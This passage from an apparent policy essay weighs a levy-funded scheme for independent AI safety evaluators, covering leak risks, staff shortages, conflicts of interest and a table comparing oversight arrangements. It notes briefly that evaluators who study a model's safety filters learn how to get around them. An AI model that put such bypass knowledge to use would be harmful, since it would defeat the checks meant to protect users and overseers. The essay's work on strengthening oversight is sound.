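A levy doesn't guarantee independence. Drug companies' fees came with promises from the FDA about how quickly it would decide, and AI developers might ask for something similar. The law should fix the levy without linking it to review speed, and should prevent both ministers and companies from interfering with the body's right to publish. Developers could also fairly complain if random assignment gave them an incompetent evaluator, so the body would have to remove evaluators who did badly in repeat checks.

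### Secrets, scarce people and conflicts of interest

Every extra evaluator is another possible source of leaks. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters learns how to get around them, and could misuse that knowledge or have it stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target.

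Evaluators pose less of a security risk when they work inside the company. Six METR staff using Anthropic's computers add little to the risk from Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic can log what they open. Sending the same material to METR's servers would give attackers a second target. A levy scheme should therefore have evaluators do their most sensitive work on the developer's premises, even though this makes them depend on the developer for equipment.

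The shortage of people is harder to solve. Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, nearly enough to fund the levy scheme for two years. METR lists eight reviews or evaluations of Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026, as well as its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and it now has assignments inside both companies. If its methods miss a kind of problem, the outside checks on both developers may miss it too.

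In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt had a great deal of material to review and a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Employee-level access at ten developers would produce far more records than 60 people could read, so they would have to choose a few questions and investigate them thoroughly.

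Few evaluators are free of conflicts of interest. Even METR, which takes no payment for its evaluations, relies on developers for access. Citing The Information, thezvi reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and adds that Goodfire turned the idea down. That refusal is somewhat reassuring, but a company that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on friendly terms with developers. A large consultancy such as Accenture, whose AI business is also working with Anthropic, may want other contracts from the companies it evaluates.

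Anthropic says its evaluators must not own a stake in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Such rules can exclude too many people when experts are scarce. If 20 of the 60 evaluators had recently worked for an AI developer, barring all 20 would remove a third of the workforce. Barring each of them only from assessing a former employer would remove the clearest conflict and let them assess the other nine companies.

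The table compares the main arrangements. Entries for the last three describe proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Publication | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluator under the EU Code | Developer, with reasons | Developer or the evaluator's donors | "Adequate" access that the developer arranges | Evaluator, within its confidentiality agreement | None |
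| METR at Anthropic | Developer | METR takes no payment | Close to an employee's | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | None |
| OpenAI's pilots | Developer | Not stated; METR takes no payment | Agreed separately with each organisation | Differs by organisation | None |
| Auditor under the White House Accord | Developer | Developer, presumably | Not stated | Reports to the board committee; no promise of a public report | None; the company could act on a report |
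| Government research centre | Defense Department | Government | Through the voluntary federal framework | Government decides | None under the present order |
| Licensed private regulator | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer | Licence rules or the regulator's own terms | Government could set rules | Possible, if the government grants it |
| Levy with assigned evaluators | Public body, at random | Fund from the levy | Set by law | Report to the overseer at once; public body settles redactions | One extension, with written reasons |
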